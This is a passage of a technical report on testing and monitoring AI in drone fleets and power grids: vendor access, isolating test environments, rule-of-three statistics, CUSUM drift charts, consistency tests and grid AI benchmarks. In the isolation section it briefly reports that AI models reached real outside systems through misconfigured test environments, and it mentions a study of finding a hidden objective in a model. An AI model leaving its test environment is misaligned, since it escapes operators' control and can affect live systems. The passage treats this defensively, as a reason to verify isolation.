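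CISA recommends starting with simple, fast tests, then running realistic ones with hardware in the loop, and only then testing in production. This order is sensible because the early tests catch easily fixed mistakes with little effort. But the results can be hard to combine. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in US defence projects, where different organisations run the contractor's tests, the development tests and the operational tests, and the tests differ in their aims and realism.

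Testers can check a simulator by running some of the same cases in real flight. An operator could fly 30 staged approaches to a wire, then recreate them in the simulator. If the software detects the wire in 22 of the real approaches and 29 of the simulated ones, the simulation is too easy, and a thousand more simulated successes would be weak evidence that the software detects wires in real flight.

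### Getting access to models and data

The operator needs only the inputs and outputs for most of these tests, so a vendor can keep its model secret. Finding the cause of a failure, or a fault that no test has triggered, may require more information. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

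The time to obtain access is before signing the contract. CISA recommends the first five of these terms, and the last two would help with the tests above:

- The vendor explains which features use AI, lists the software components and states where the models run.
- The vendor tells the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The contract says where the operator's data may go and whether the vendor may train on them.
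- The product can run on the operator's premises, without a constant internet connection.
- The operator can switch AI features off.
- The operator, or an independent tester bound to confidentiality, may test every version before and during use.
- The vendor keeps each old version available for two years, so that the operator can rerun it after an incident.

A small utility may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a large vendor. It can still test the product from the outside, and it should give the product less authority if the vendor won't explain failures.

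Sometimes the vendor and the customer each have data they can't or won't share. Seif and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense may lack access to a company's training data, while security rules stop the department from sharing its own. A utility that won't release its network diagrams faces the same difficulty. The vendor can deliver the model as a sealed package that runs on the utility's computers, so neither side has to hand over its files. The utility should keep some test cases to itself, or the vendor may tune the model to pass them.

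Logs may also contain personal data that the operator can't legally share without consent. A drone can film people's gardens, and a household's electricity readings can show when its members are away. The operator can blur faces, combine the readings of whole streets, set deletion dates and replace names with codes. Rao and colleagues point out that codes alone aren't enough, since times and details of activity can still identify someone. Security-sensitive details such as network diagrams and protection settings belong in a separate store that fewer people can open. CISA warns that a central collection of operational data could help an attacker plan a more damaging attack.

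Other companies may hold part of the evidence. After the Iberian blackout, grid operators in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, but in Spain "the collection of third-party data proved more challenging", according to the report summary in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. A grid operator can require companies, as a condition of connection, to record data with a set clock accuracy and hand over the files by a deadline. A drone company can ask the same of its weather data supplier.

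Many control systems run on isolated networks with no internet connection, and one workshop participant asked how anyone could monitor AI there. CISA recommends pushing the necessary data out through one-way transfers and audited holding areas, so that the AI system never has a permanent route in. The strictest version is a data diode, a device with a light source on the inside and only a light detector on the outside, so that nothing can travel back. A diode suits shadow running, where no output needs to return. But if the tests find a fault, the warning has to reach the control room by telephone or on a separate screen. Updates also need their own route in, such as a storage device that staff scan for malware before checking the file's hash.

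### Testing the isolation

A test environment is safe only if nothing in it can affect the real system. Otherwise, a simulated emergency could open a real breaker, or a test message could appear on a live screen and mislead staff. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that misconfigured test environments let AI models reach real outside systems in 2026. The operator therefore has to test the environment's isolation as well as the AI.

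Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recommends checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs while it runs. For a grid or drone laboratory, the check should also cover links to live equipment, including wireless connections, remote-support lines and passwords that work on both the test and live systems. Engineers can set up a harmless receiving computer on the real network and try to contact it from inside the test environment. They should first send the same message from somewhere that is allowed to reach it. If that message doesn't arrive, the receiver is probably broken, and a failed attempt from the test environment wouldn't show that the environment is isolated.

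The operator should name one person to sign off the check, because the vendor and the operator can each assume the other has done it. That person should repeat the check whenever anyone changes the network, the test software or the equipment. Any unexpected outside connection during the test should automatically cut the link and stop the run. Engineers should trigger this cut-off on purpose before the first real test.

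## Working out how much evidence is enough

Before acting on a result, an operator needs to know how easily chance could explain it. A drone fleet may go a month without a crash because it is safe or because it was lucky, and a forecasting tool may have a bad week because the model has declined or because the weather was unusual. According to Rao and colleagues, one participant in the NIST workshops called recording this uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The arithmetic is mostly simple, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for real fleets and grids. Examples without a named source use invented figures.

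### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still plausible after a clean record, we set this expression to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

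For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/*n*, a record this long with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound and the formula the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large *n*. The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew about the system before the test.

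Now take a company that flies 50 drones for four hours a day each, or 200 hours a day in total. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours, it needs 30,000 hours without a failure, which takes 150 days. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because at one failure every 10,000 hours the fleet would have a failure every 50 days. For failures that could kill someone, the company might want to show a rate below one in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 411 years.

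NASA researchers ran into the same problem with aircraft software decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. The paper also explains that software has a failure rate, even though it never wears out, because design faults are present from the start and cause a failure when an input triggers them. The rate therefore depends on which inputs the system receives.

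If the fleet has one failure during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3. One failure in 30,000 hours therefore leaves a bound of about one in 6,300 hours. If the company then extended the test to 47,400 hours, where one failure in total would support the original claim, the fleet would get a second chance to pass. A fleet that really fails once in 10,000 hours would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The company should therefore fix the length of the test and the number of failures it will allow before the test starts.

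A good system can also fail the test. A fleet with a true rate of one failure in 30,000 hours is three times better than the claim requires, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is more likely to pass good systems, but it costs more.

The same calculation gives the number of staged approaches needed to test the drone's wire detector, which had to detect the wire in at least 99% of 500 approaches. Five misses would meet that requirement, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.1%, at 95% confidence. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of wires, the operator can accept at most one miss in 500 approaches, or none in 299.

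The estimate from the power-line photographs was rough. Five defects in 500 unflagged photographs suggested about 98 among all 9,800. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 227, so the model may have found anywhere from 40% to 82% of all defects. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as much checking. If the engineers checked 2,000 photographs and found 20 defects, the range would narrow to between 50% and 71%.

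### Counting the right trials

Independence is the easiest assumption for operators to break. A drone that hovers beside a wire for 30 seconds may record 300 nearly identical images, which the operator should count as one approach. Fifty drones that leave the same warehouse on the same morning fly in the same weather. If the 150 days run from April to August, the fleet could complete all 30,000 hours without encountering ice.

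Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. They treat each decision as one trial, but acknowledge that consecutive decisions may be linked, so independence is "only approximate, at best". Their main concern is records that count errors without giving their type. If a log shows four errors in 50,000 decisions, it matters a great deal whether the monitor braked unnecessarily four times or missed four dangers. They found that conclusions from such records can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors make cautious assumptions about the missing detail.

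### Evidence other than flight hours

No company can test for 411 years, so a claim about very rare failures has to use other evidence, which brings in other assumptions.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than crashes. Suppose the fleet passes within two metres of an obstacle 60 times in 30,000 hours, and engineers estimate that one such pass in a hundred would end in a collision. That suggests one collision in 50,000 hours. The estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-a-hundred figure, and it leaves out crashes that happen without a near miss beforehand. The two MK30 drones at Pendleton shut down their propellers in clear air, so counting close passes would have given no warning.

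Engineers can concentrate simulation on dangerous situations, then weight the results by how often those situations occur in real use. If a drone meets a wire in a strong gust once in 1,000 hours, and the software fails in 10 of 10,000 simulated encounters, this cause should produce about one failure in a million hours. The calculation assumes that the simulator is realistic, that the gust frequency is right and that engineers have thought of every dangerous situation. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulators, very detailed data or exact prior estimates.

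Running tests faster than real time helps some systems much more than others. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could reach their target in 1.3 years, while a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. A day-ahead demand forecast also runs infrequently, so an operator can replay ten years of it in an afternoon. But those ten years may contain only 12 severe freezes. If the forecast handled all 12 well, it could still fail in up to 22% of future ones, and replaying the same 12 wouldn't lower that figure.

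Engineers can test a sensor or battery on a bench thousands of times, but combining the results for different parts is difficult. If a main detector and its backup each fail once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this independence for separately written programs at such low failure rates. If any one of several parts can cause a crash, engineers have to add up the upper bounds on their failure rates, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining these conservative bounds makes the result even more conservative. For example, if five parts are tested separately for 30,000 hours each without a failure, their combined bound is one failure in 2,000 hours. If all five ran together for 30,000 hours without a failure, the bound would be one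 in 10,000. The joint test could also reveal faults in how the parts interact.

Design limits reduce the harm a failure can do, for example by keeping the drone light, slow or away from people. Another option is run-time assurance, in which an independent monitor switches control from a complex function to a simpler, verified one before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses it as a way to reduce the risks of AI in aviation. If a monitor catches 99% of dangerous failures, the AI needs to fail less than once in 100,000 hours to meet the one-in-10-million target. The fleet could show this with about four years of flying without a dangerous failure. But the operator also has to show that the monitor catches 99% of these failures, including those caused by a sensor that the AI and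 the monitor share.

### Why an update may restart the count

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the software version the claim covers, and every new version of a driverless car's software needs some testing on the road. The paper adds that carrying over old results is probably infeasible for machine-learning components because the models are so hard to explain.

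This limits what a company can prove with a small fleet. If the vendor updates the software every 30 days, the 50 drones fly 6,000 hours on each version, and even a record with no failures can't support a claim of less than one failure per 2,000 hours. The company could update less often, or pool its hours with other operators that fly the same version under similar conditions.

Discarding the old record entirely is wasteful, though, and assessors can give it partial credit instead. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, since adverse situations made up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They also assumed 80% confidence, before any testing, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000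 driving situations in each season. They then took the least favourable starting beliefs that fit these assumptions and calculated how confident an assessor could be that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer situations.

With 200 clean summer situations and no winter record, the result was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raised it to 89.9%. The winter record had about the same effect as 120 summer situations, and further winter driving raised the result by less and less.

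The software stayed the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad mention related methods for vehicles that have changed, but these methods assume that the change was an improvement, which is usually what the operator of a retrained model is trying to find out.

### Catching a slow decline

A forecast that gets slightly worse rarely produces one dramatic failure. Suppose the average daily error of a utility's demand forecast has been 2.0%, varying from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and the average then rises to 2.4%. This is still below the 3% limit in the earlier example, but the utility would want to know before it gets worse.

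The simplest control chart raises an alarm when a single day's error is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 3.2% or below 0.8%. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm on 0.27% of days, or about one day in 370. After the rise to 2.4%, the chance of an alarm is about 2.3% a day, so the alarm takes 44 days on average and more than 100 days one time in ten. The chart considers each day separately, so three weeks of slightly high errors don't trigger an alarm if each day's error is within the limits.

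A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small deviations. The operator first converts each day's error *x* into standard deviations from the old average, *y* = (*x* − 2.0)/0.4, and then keeps two running totals that start at zero:

*U*ₜ = max(0, *U*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*)

*L*ₜ = max(0, *L*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ − *k*)

*U* grows when errors are high and *L* when they are low. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds the decision limit *h*. The reference value *k* is the daily deviation that the chart ignores. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift the operator most wants to catch, because no other value catches that shift sooner at the same rate of false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5, and a common choice for *h* is 5. Here are nine days after the forecast has got worse.

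| Day | Error (%) | *y* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5.50 (alarm) |

No single day came near 3.2%, so the simpler chart would not have raised an alarm. The CUSUM also gives a rough date for when the decline began, since *U* was last at zero just before day 1. Engineers can check what changed around then.

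The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average delays for both charts. The table applies them to the demand forecast.

| New average error | Three-standard-deviation chart | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5, two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (no change) | False alarm every 370 days | False alarm every 465 days |
| 2.2% | 155 days | 38 days |
| 2.4% | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2.8% | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
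| 3.2% | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

The CUSUM catches small shifts much sooner than the simpler chart and has fewer false alarms. The simpler chart is slightly faster when the forecast suddenly becomes much worse, so many people run both. Running both causes more false alarms, perhaps one every 200 days.

### How many false alarms to accept

At one false alarm every 465 days per system, a utility that runs a CUSUM on each of sixty systems would get one about every eight days, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong will soon stop investigating. The utility can raise *h* to get fewer false alarms, but then real declines take longer to detect. Lowering *h* to 4 cuts the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10 days to about 8, but each system then gives a false alarm about every 170 days. The lower limit makes sense where a decline has serious consequences and an investigation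 takes an hour, but probably not for a tool that drafts routine reports.

After a repair, the operator can also make the chart temporarily more sensitive by starting both totals at 2.5 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. According to the textbook chapter, this reduces the average delay from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

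All these figures assume that errors on different days are independent, but demand forecast errors usually aren't. A heatwave that makes Monday's forecast wrong will probably make Tuesday's wrong too. If the correlation between two days' errors is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each extra day between them, ten days carry about as much information as four independent ones. The CUSUM treats each day of a hot week as a separate warning. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* found that, for a close relative of the CUSUM, the time between false alarms shrinks as this kind of correlation rises.

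The simpler chart can also produce too many false alarms, depending on how engineers calculate its limits. Many estimate the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive days. A correlation of 0.5 makes those differences smaller, so the estimate comes out at 0.28 points instead of 0.4. The upper limit then falls from 3.2% to about 2.85%, and false alarms occur on about one day in 30 instead of one in 370.

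One remedy is to predict each day's error from the previous day's and chart only the remainder. Another is to keep the ordinary errors and adjust the limits. Wieringa (1998) compared the two for the simpler chart and found that adjusted limits work better when consecutive values tend to move together. In the demand example, this is because yesterday's high error predicts half of today's excess once the average has risen to 2.4%, so only half of the decline appears in the remainder.

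A utility can adjust the limits without much theory. It can run the chart over two or three past years in which the forecast worked well, count the alarms, and raise *h* until there are few enough. If errors are always higher in summer, it should also calculate a separate average for each season, because otherwise the chart will raise false alarms every summer.

### When the inputs change

Error charts need ground truth, which can take weeks or months to arrive. Inputs are available immediately, so operators often monitor them as well. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. The operator sorts an input into bands and compares the share of values in each band during a reference period, *p*ᵢ, with the recent share, *q*ᵢ:

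PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Suppose that in past winters 20% of days were below 20°F, 60% were between 20°F and 40°F, and 20% were warmer. This winter the shares are 5%, 55% and 40%. The three terms of the population stability index are 0.208, 0.004 and 0.139, which add up to 0.35. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large change.

A large change doesn't mean the forecast has got worse. This winter is milder, and if the model is inaccurate mainly in deep cold, its errors may well have fallen. In the driverless car example, the move from winter to summer changed the inputs but was expected, if anything, to make driving safer.

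Concept drift can also make the forecast worse, even if the PSI stays at zero. If thousands of households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, demand on a cold morning may be 300 MW higher than last winter even though temperatures are exactly the same.

Combinations of inputs can also change unnoticed. Suppose half of a drone's flights are at dusk and half are in drizzle, with a quarter in both. If the company changes its schedule so that all the drizzle flights are at dusk, the share of flights in both conditions doubles. The PSIs for light and rain would both remain zero, even if drizzle at dusk is the one condition the obstacle detector can't handle.

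Small samples also inflate the PSI. If nothing has changed and the reference period is long, the PSI still averages about (*B* − 1)/*n* for *B* bands and *n* recent values. Thirty daily temperatures in ten bands would therefore give about 0.3, above the usual threshold. The operator can use fewer bands, wait for more data, or calculate the PSI for past months to see what is normal. An input alarm is best treated as a reason to check the system's outputs sooner, not as proof that the system has failed.

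### Asking the same question again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently general-purpose AI models, such as those behind control-room assistants, answer the same questions. They used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture are without steam. They arranged the questions in 136 groups of four close variants and ran each question six times on 18 models.

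The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. On that measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

For a single question, if *c* of the six runs are correct, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

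*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but 33% for consistency. The score for a group is the product of the scores for its four questions.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would answer all 16 questions correctly only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions where the result varied. Asking an assistant three times and taking the majority answer can help when the result varies, but it will repeat the error on questions the assistant consistently gets wrong.

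Small changes in a question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group of four variants, usually only one variant caused trouble, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. An operator that tests an assistant with one wording of an alarm message therefore learns little about how the assistant will handle a slightly different wording.

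A second model may not be much of a safeguard either. In one group of four spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, while the other three caused few problems. An operator that uses one company's model to check another's should measure how often they are wrong together.

These percentages don't predict how often an assistant would fail in a control room. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and the models had no tools. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, but the researchers didn't test them repeatedly, so the results can't show whether a tired dispatcher would be more consistent than the models.

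An operator can run the same kind of test on its own cases. If an assistant puts the failed transformer in the wrong place on one run in twenty, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. But the operator also needs many different cases. Suppose engineers run 30 recorded storms 100 times each and find no errors. By the rule of three, the assistant could still fail every time on up to about 10% of new storms, because the test included only 30 different ones. The same rule would put the error rate below 0.1% if each of the 3,000 runs had used a different storm.

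The operator should run these tests with the settings that staff will use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model in the study, scored 92.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 74.3% at its lowest. More reasoning helped much less with images, which matters for drone inspections. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. An operator that moves an assistant to a cheaper setting needs to repeat the consistency test, even though the model's name and version stay the same.

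## Testing AI used to run electricity grids

Each vendor of AI tools for grid control rooms tests its product in its own way, so a utility choosing between them can't tell whether one tool's score of 95% is better than another's 90%. The industry has no agreed procedure that tests a tool in ordinary and rare grid conditions, includes the staff who will use it, scores the effects on the grid, and repeats the test after an update. Several organisations have built parts of such a procedure.

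The gap matters more as AI gets closer to live operations. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that support control-room staff in real time. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has developed aLLarMa, an application that lets staff ask a language model questions about live alarms and operating data.

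### TAIGR, AMARANTH and Mjölnir

In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory held the first workshop of the Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) initiative. Utilities, vendors, federal regulators and academics met for two days. According to the laboratory's own account, Huffman's *TAIGR* (2025), vendors were eager to sell AI tools, but many acknowledged that they had no systematic method to evaluate the risks.

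The laboratory modelled TAIGR on CyTRICS, a Department of Energy programme that tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. Participation is voluntary, and experts from utilities, national laboratories and the federal government vet the method. The laboratory can also offer a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts. TAIGR's working groups are supposed to write the test procedures, but no procedures appear to be public as of December 2026.

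CyTRICS is only partly a good model for testing AI. If a protection relay has a security flaw, every copy has it, so one laboratory can find it for all buyers. But a demand forecasting tool that works well in Texas may do badly in Maine, where winters are much colder. A laboratory could certify that the tool handles a data feed that stops updating, but each utility would still have to measure the tool's accuracy on local demand.

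The workshop also led to a research project called AMARANTH, which has produced a way to measure drift. The laboratory developed it with AVEVA, an industrial software company, and AVEVA's Alex Jenkins presented the results in May 2026 (Jenkins, 2026, *AI Safety on the Electric Power Grid*). The method uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution, *q*, differs from another, *p*:

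*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The population stability index is the sum of this measure in both directions. Here, though, it compares actual with predicted demand, so it requires ground truth. A low value puts the model in a green zone. Higher values put it in a yellow zone, where staff should plan to retrain it, or a red zone, where they should no longer rely on it.

Jenkins trained four models on ERCOT demand from 2002 to 2016 and tested them on demand from 2017 to 2025. Each model's "useful lifetime" was the time before it reached the red zone.

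| Model | Weeks in green zone | Weeks in yellow zone | Useful lifetime (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVEVA's own algorithm | 215 | 54 | 269 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 17 | 55 | 72 |
| SARIMA (a seasonal statistical model) | 16 | 37 | 53 |
| Linear regression | 17 | 36 | 53 |

The three coloured zones give staff a clear signal, and the method works with any type of model. But the comparison comes from the company that sells the winning algorithm. The other three models all left the green zone after 16 or 17 weeks. If the test began in January, they left around the end of April, so the cause may have been the start of hot weather rather than a lasting decline. A model that was poor from the beginning would also have a short lifetime, even if it never drifted.

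Few utilities would leave a forecasting model unchanged for five years. For its two longer datasets, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trained new models every month to adapt to concept drift.

The measure can also miss errors in timing. If *p* and *q* record how often each level of demand occurs, a forecast with the right peak at the wrong hour can still get a perfect score. Suppose demand is 4,000 MW at 3 p.m. and 5,000 MW at 7 p.m., and the forecast swaps the two. The distributions match exactly, but the utility will be 1,000 MW short at 7 p.m. if it relies on the forecast. It should therefore use this measure alongside the hourly error.

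The vendors' complaint is now partly out of date for cyberattacks. In April 2026, the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed (Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). Utilities and vendors can upload a model, run simulated attacks on it, and see how likely it is to behave incorrectly or reveal private data. Everyone uses the same platform, so results for different models are directly comparable. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would fund more AI testbeds from 2026 to 2030, also to simulate cyberattacks.

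A model that resists every attack can still underestimate demand during a freeze. Uploading only the model also leaves the utility's data feeds, screens and staff untested.

### Testing what language models know

EPRI has built the best-known test of language models for the power industry. According to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), 94 experts wrote and reviewed questions in 35 fields. The models answered multiple-choice questions first without web search and then with it, followed by open-ended questions with web search. EPRI ran each model three times and reported the median. Hard questions counted three times as much as easy ones. The scores below come from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025).

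| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Behr (2025) reports in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that GPT-5 scored 63% on the hardest open-ended questions and the other models scored 46% to 59%.

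Guessing explains little of the drop in scores between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If every question had four options, a model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88%. Removing the options would lower its score by only four points, whereas these models' scores fell by 21 to 36. Recognising a correct answer is probably much easier than producing one, and control-room staff need a tool that can produce one.

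All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones have overtaken them. According to EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, the test is now a live benchmark to which EPRI adds new models, so a buyer should look up current scores. The next phase should be more informative because it will test AI assistants in utilities' daily work. Meanwhile, the EPRI Journal recommends starting with uses where errors are easy to detect and do little harm.

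*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) contains 200 questions that test for particular mistakes, such as accepting a false premise or answering when the model should abstain. Ten models answered 39% of the questions correctly on average. They did worst, at 22%, on constraint verification, which involves checking whether the grid stays within its limits.

An average over ten models doesn't show how well the best one did. Performance improved significantly when models could use a numerical solver or verified network data, so a utility should test an assistant together with the engineering software it will use.

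*ProOPF* (2026) used 121 cases to test whether language models can set up an optimal power flow calculation, which finds the cheapest way to run generators without overloading the grid. The models coped with requests that stated the exact change, such as a new limit for one generator, but struggled when they had to infer a value from a description or change the structure of the problem.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) evaluates AI agents on power engineering tasks, and PowerAgentBench, ElecBench and PFBench cover related tasks. Because there are several benchmarks, each vendor can cite the one on which its product does best.

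### Simulated grids and field trials

Since 2019, RTE, France's transmission grid operator, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents operate a simulated grid. Every five simulated minutes, an agent can switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations or change the output of generators. If a line stays overloaded, it disconnects and its power moves to other lines. A blackout ends the run. Agents score well by keeping the grid running at low cost.

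In 2020 one version of the contest included an opponent that disconnected lines, and another varied the share of renewable energy. In 2021 agents also had to warn a human operator before they lost control of the grid, and the rules limited how much of the operator's attention they could use. The European project AI4REALNET has since extended this work to cooperation between people and AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control.

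These contests are closer to real operations than a quiz, because a bad action affects everything that follows. But the simulator calculates a steady state every five minutes, so it couldn't reproduce the final collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025, which took seconds. Agents that practise on one simulator for millions of steps may also learn its quirks.

In *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, Sandia National Laboratories describes testing a single AI controller in increasingly realistic conditions. The controller keeps voltage steady by coordinating inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. After computer simulations, engineers connected it to commercial inverters and battery hardware in a laboratory while a simulator represented the rest of the grid. They could then see whether it still worked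 when messages arrived late, which the computer simulations hadn't captured.

The team next took the controller to two sites in Lubbock, Texas: a wind research facility and a microgrid (a small local grid) that includes a data centre. They ran one whole day with the controller and one without. Voltage there usually runs about 5% above normal, at the edge of the range US utilities aim for. The controller brought it closer to the target, but Sandia's article does not give the size of the improvement.

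A comparison of two days is weak evidence. Suppose average voltage naturally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference between two days then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a controller that does nothing would seem to lower the voltage by two points or more about 8% of the time. With the controller on for ten days and off for ten, in random order, the two averages would almost never differ that much by chance. The longer trial would also cover more kinds of weather.

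A good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. An assistant may correctly state how hot a transformer can safely run and still read the temperature of the wrong transformer. A quiz wouldn't reveal this mistake, but a simulation could if it included two transformers with similar names. The utility has to test the assistant with dispatchers to find out whether a tired dispatcher would notice the mistake.

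Live use is the most realistic test, but evidence from it builds up slowly. If staff consult an AI assistant in 20 emergencies over a year and its advice is right every time, it could still be wrong in up to 14% of future emergencies, at 95% confidence. If staff correct its errors without recording them, the assistant will look more reliable than it is.

### What the existing reliability rules would catch

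The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In 2024 it published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which utilities don't have to follow. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025) reported that in September 2025 there was "no widespread regulation for use of AI in the electric sector". New York has since ordered utilities to list their AI systems. Otherwise, the industry relies mostly on rules that NERC wrote for other purposes.

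The most useful provision is in standard TOP-001, which requires transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses live data to check whether the grid is within its limits and would stay within them if, for example, a line failed.

Suppose two parallel lines carry 350 MW each, and each can carry up to 600 MW in an emergency. If one fails, the other has to carry all 700 MW. An AI assistant recommends reducing the total by 50 MW because it has mistakenly used the winter limit of 650 MW in July. The advice looks reasonable and staff follow it. The next assessment uses the correct limit and shows that the loss of one line would still overload the other by 50 MW. The rule has caught the error, though the grid may have been at risk for half an hour.

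Suppose a different AI tool estimates the limits from the weather and supplies them to the assessment. If it also puts the limit at 650 MW, the assessment will show no problem. The assessment is a good check on an AI tool only if it doesn't depend on the same wrong data.

Standard TOP-010 comes closest to a rule about accuracy. Utilities must set criteria for the quality of the data and analysis behind their real-time assessments, and staff must get a warning if the alarm processor fails. Before the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, was down for more than an hour without staff realising. The warning required by TOP-010 would not appear if an AI summary left out one important alarm, because the alarm processor would still be working.

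Under EOP-004, a utility must report a complete loss of monitoring or control capability that lasts at least 30 minutes at a staffed control centre. Wrong advice from an AI assistant doesn't count as such a loss, because staff can still monitor and control the grid.

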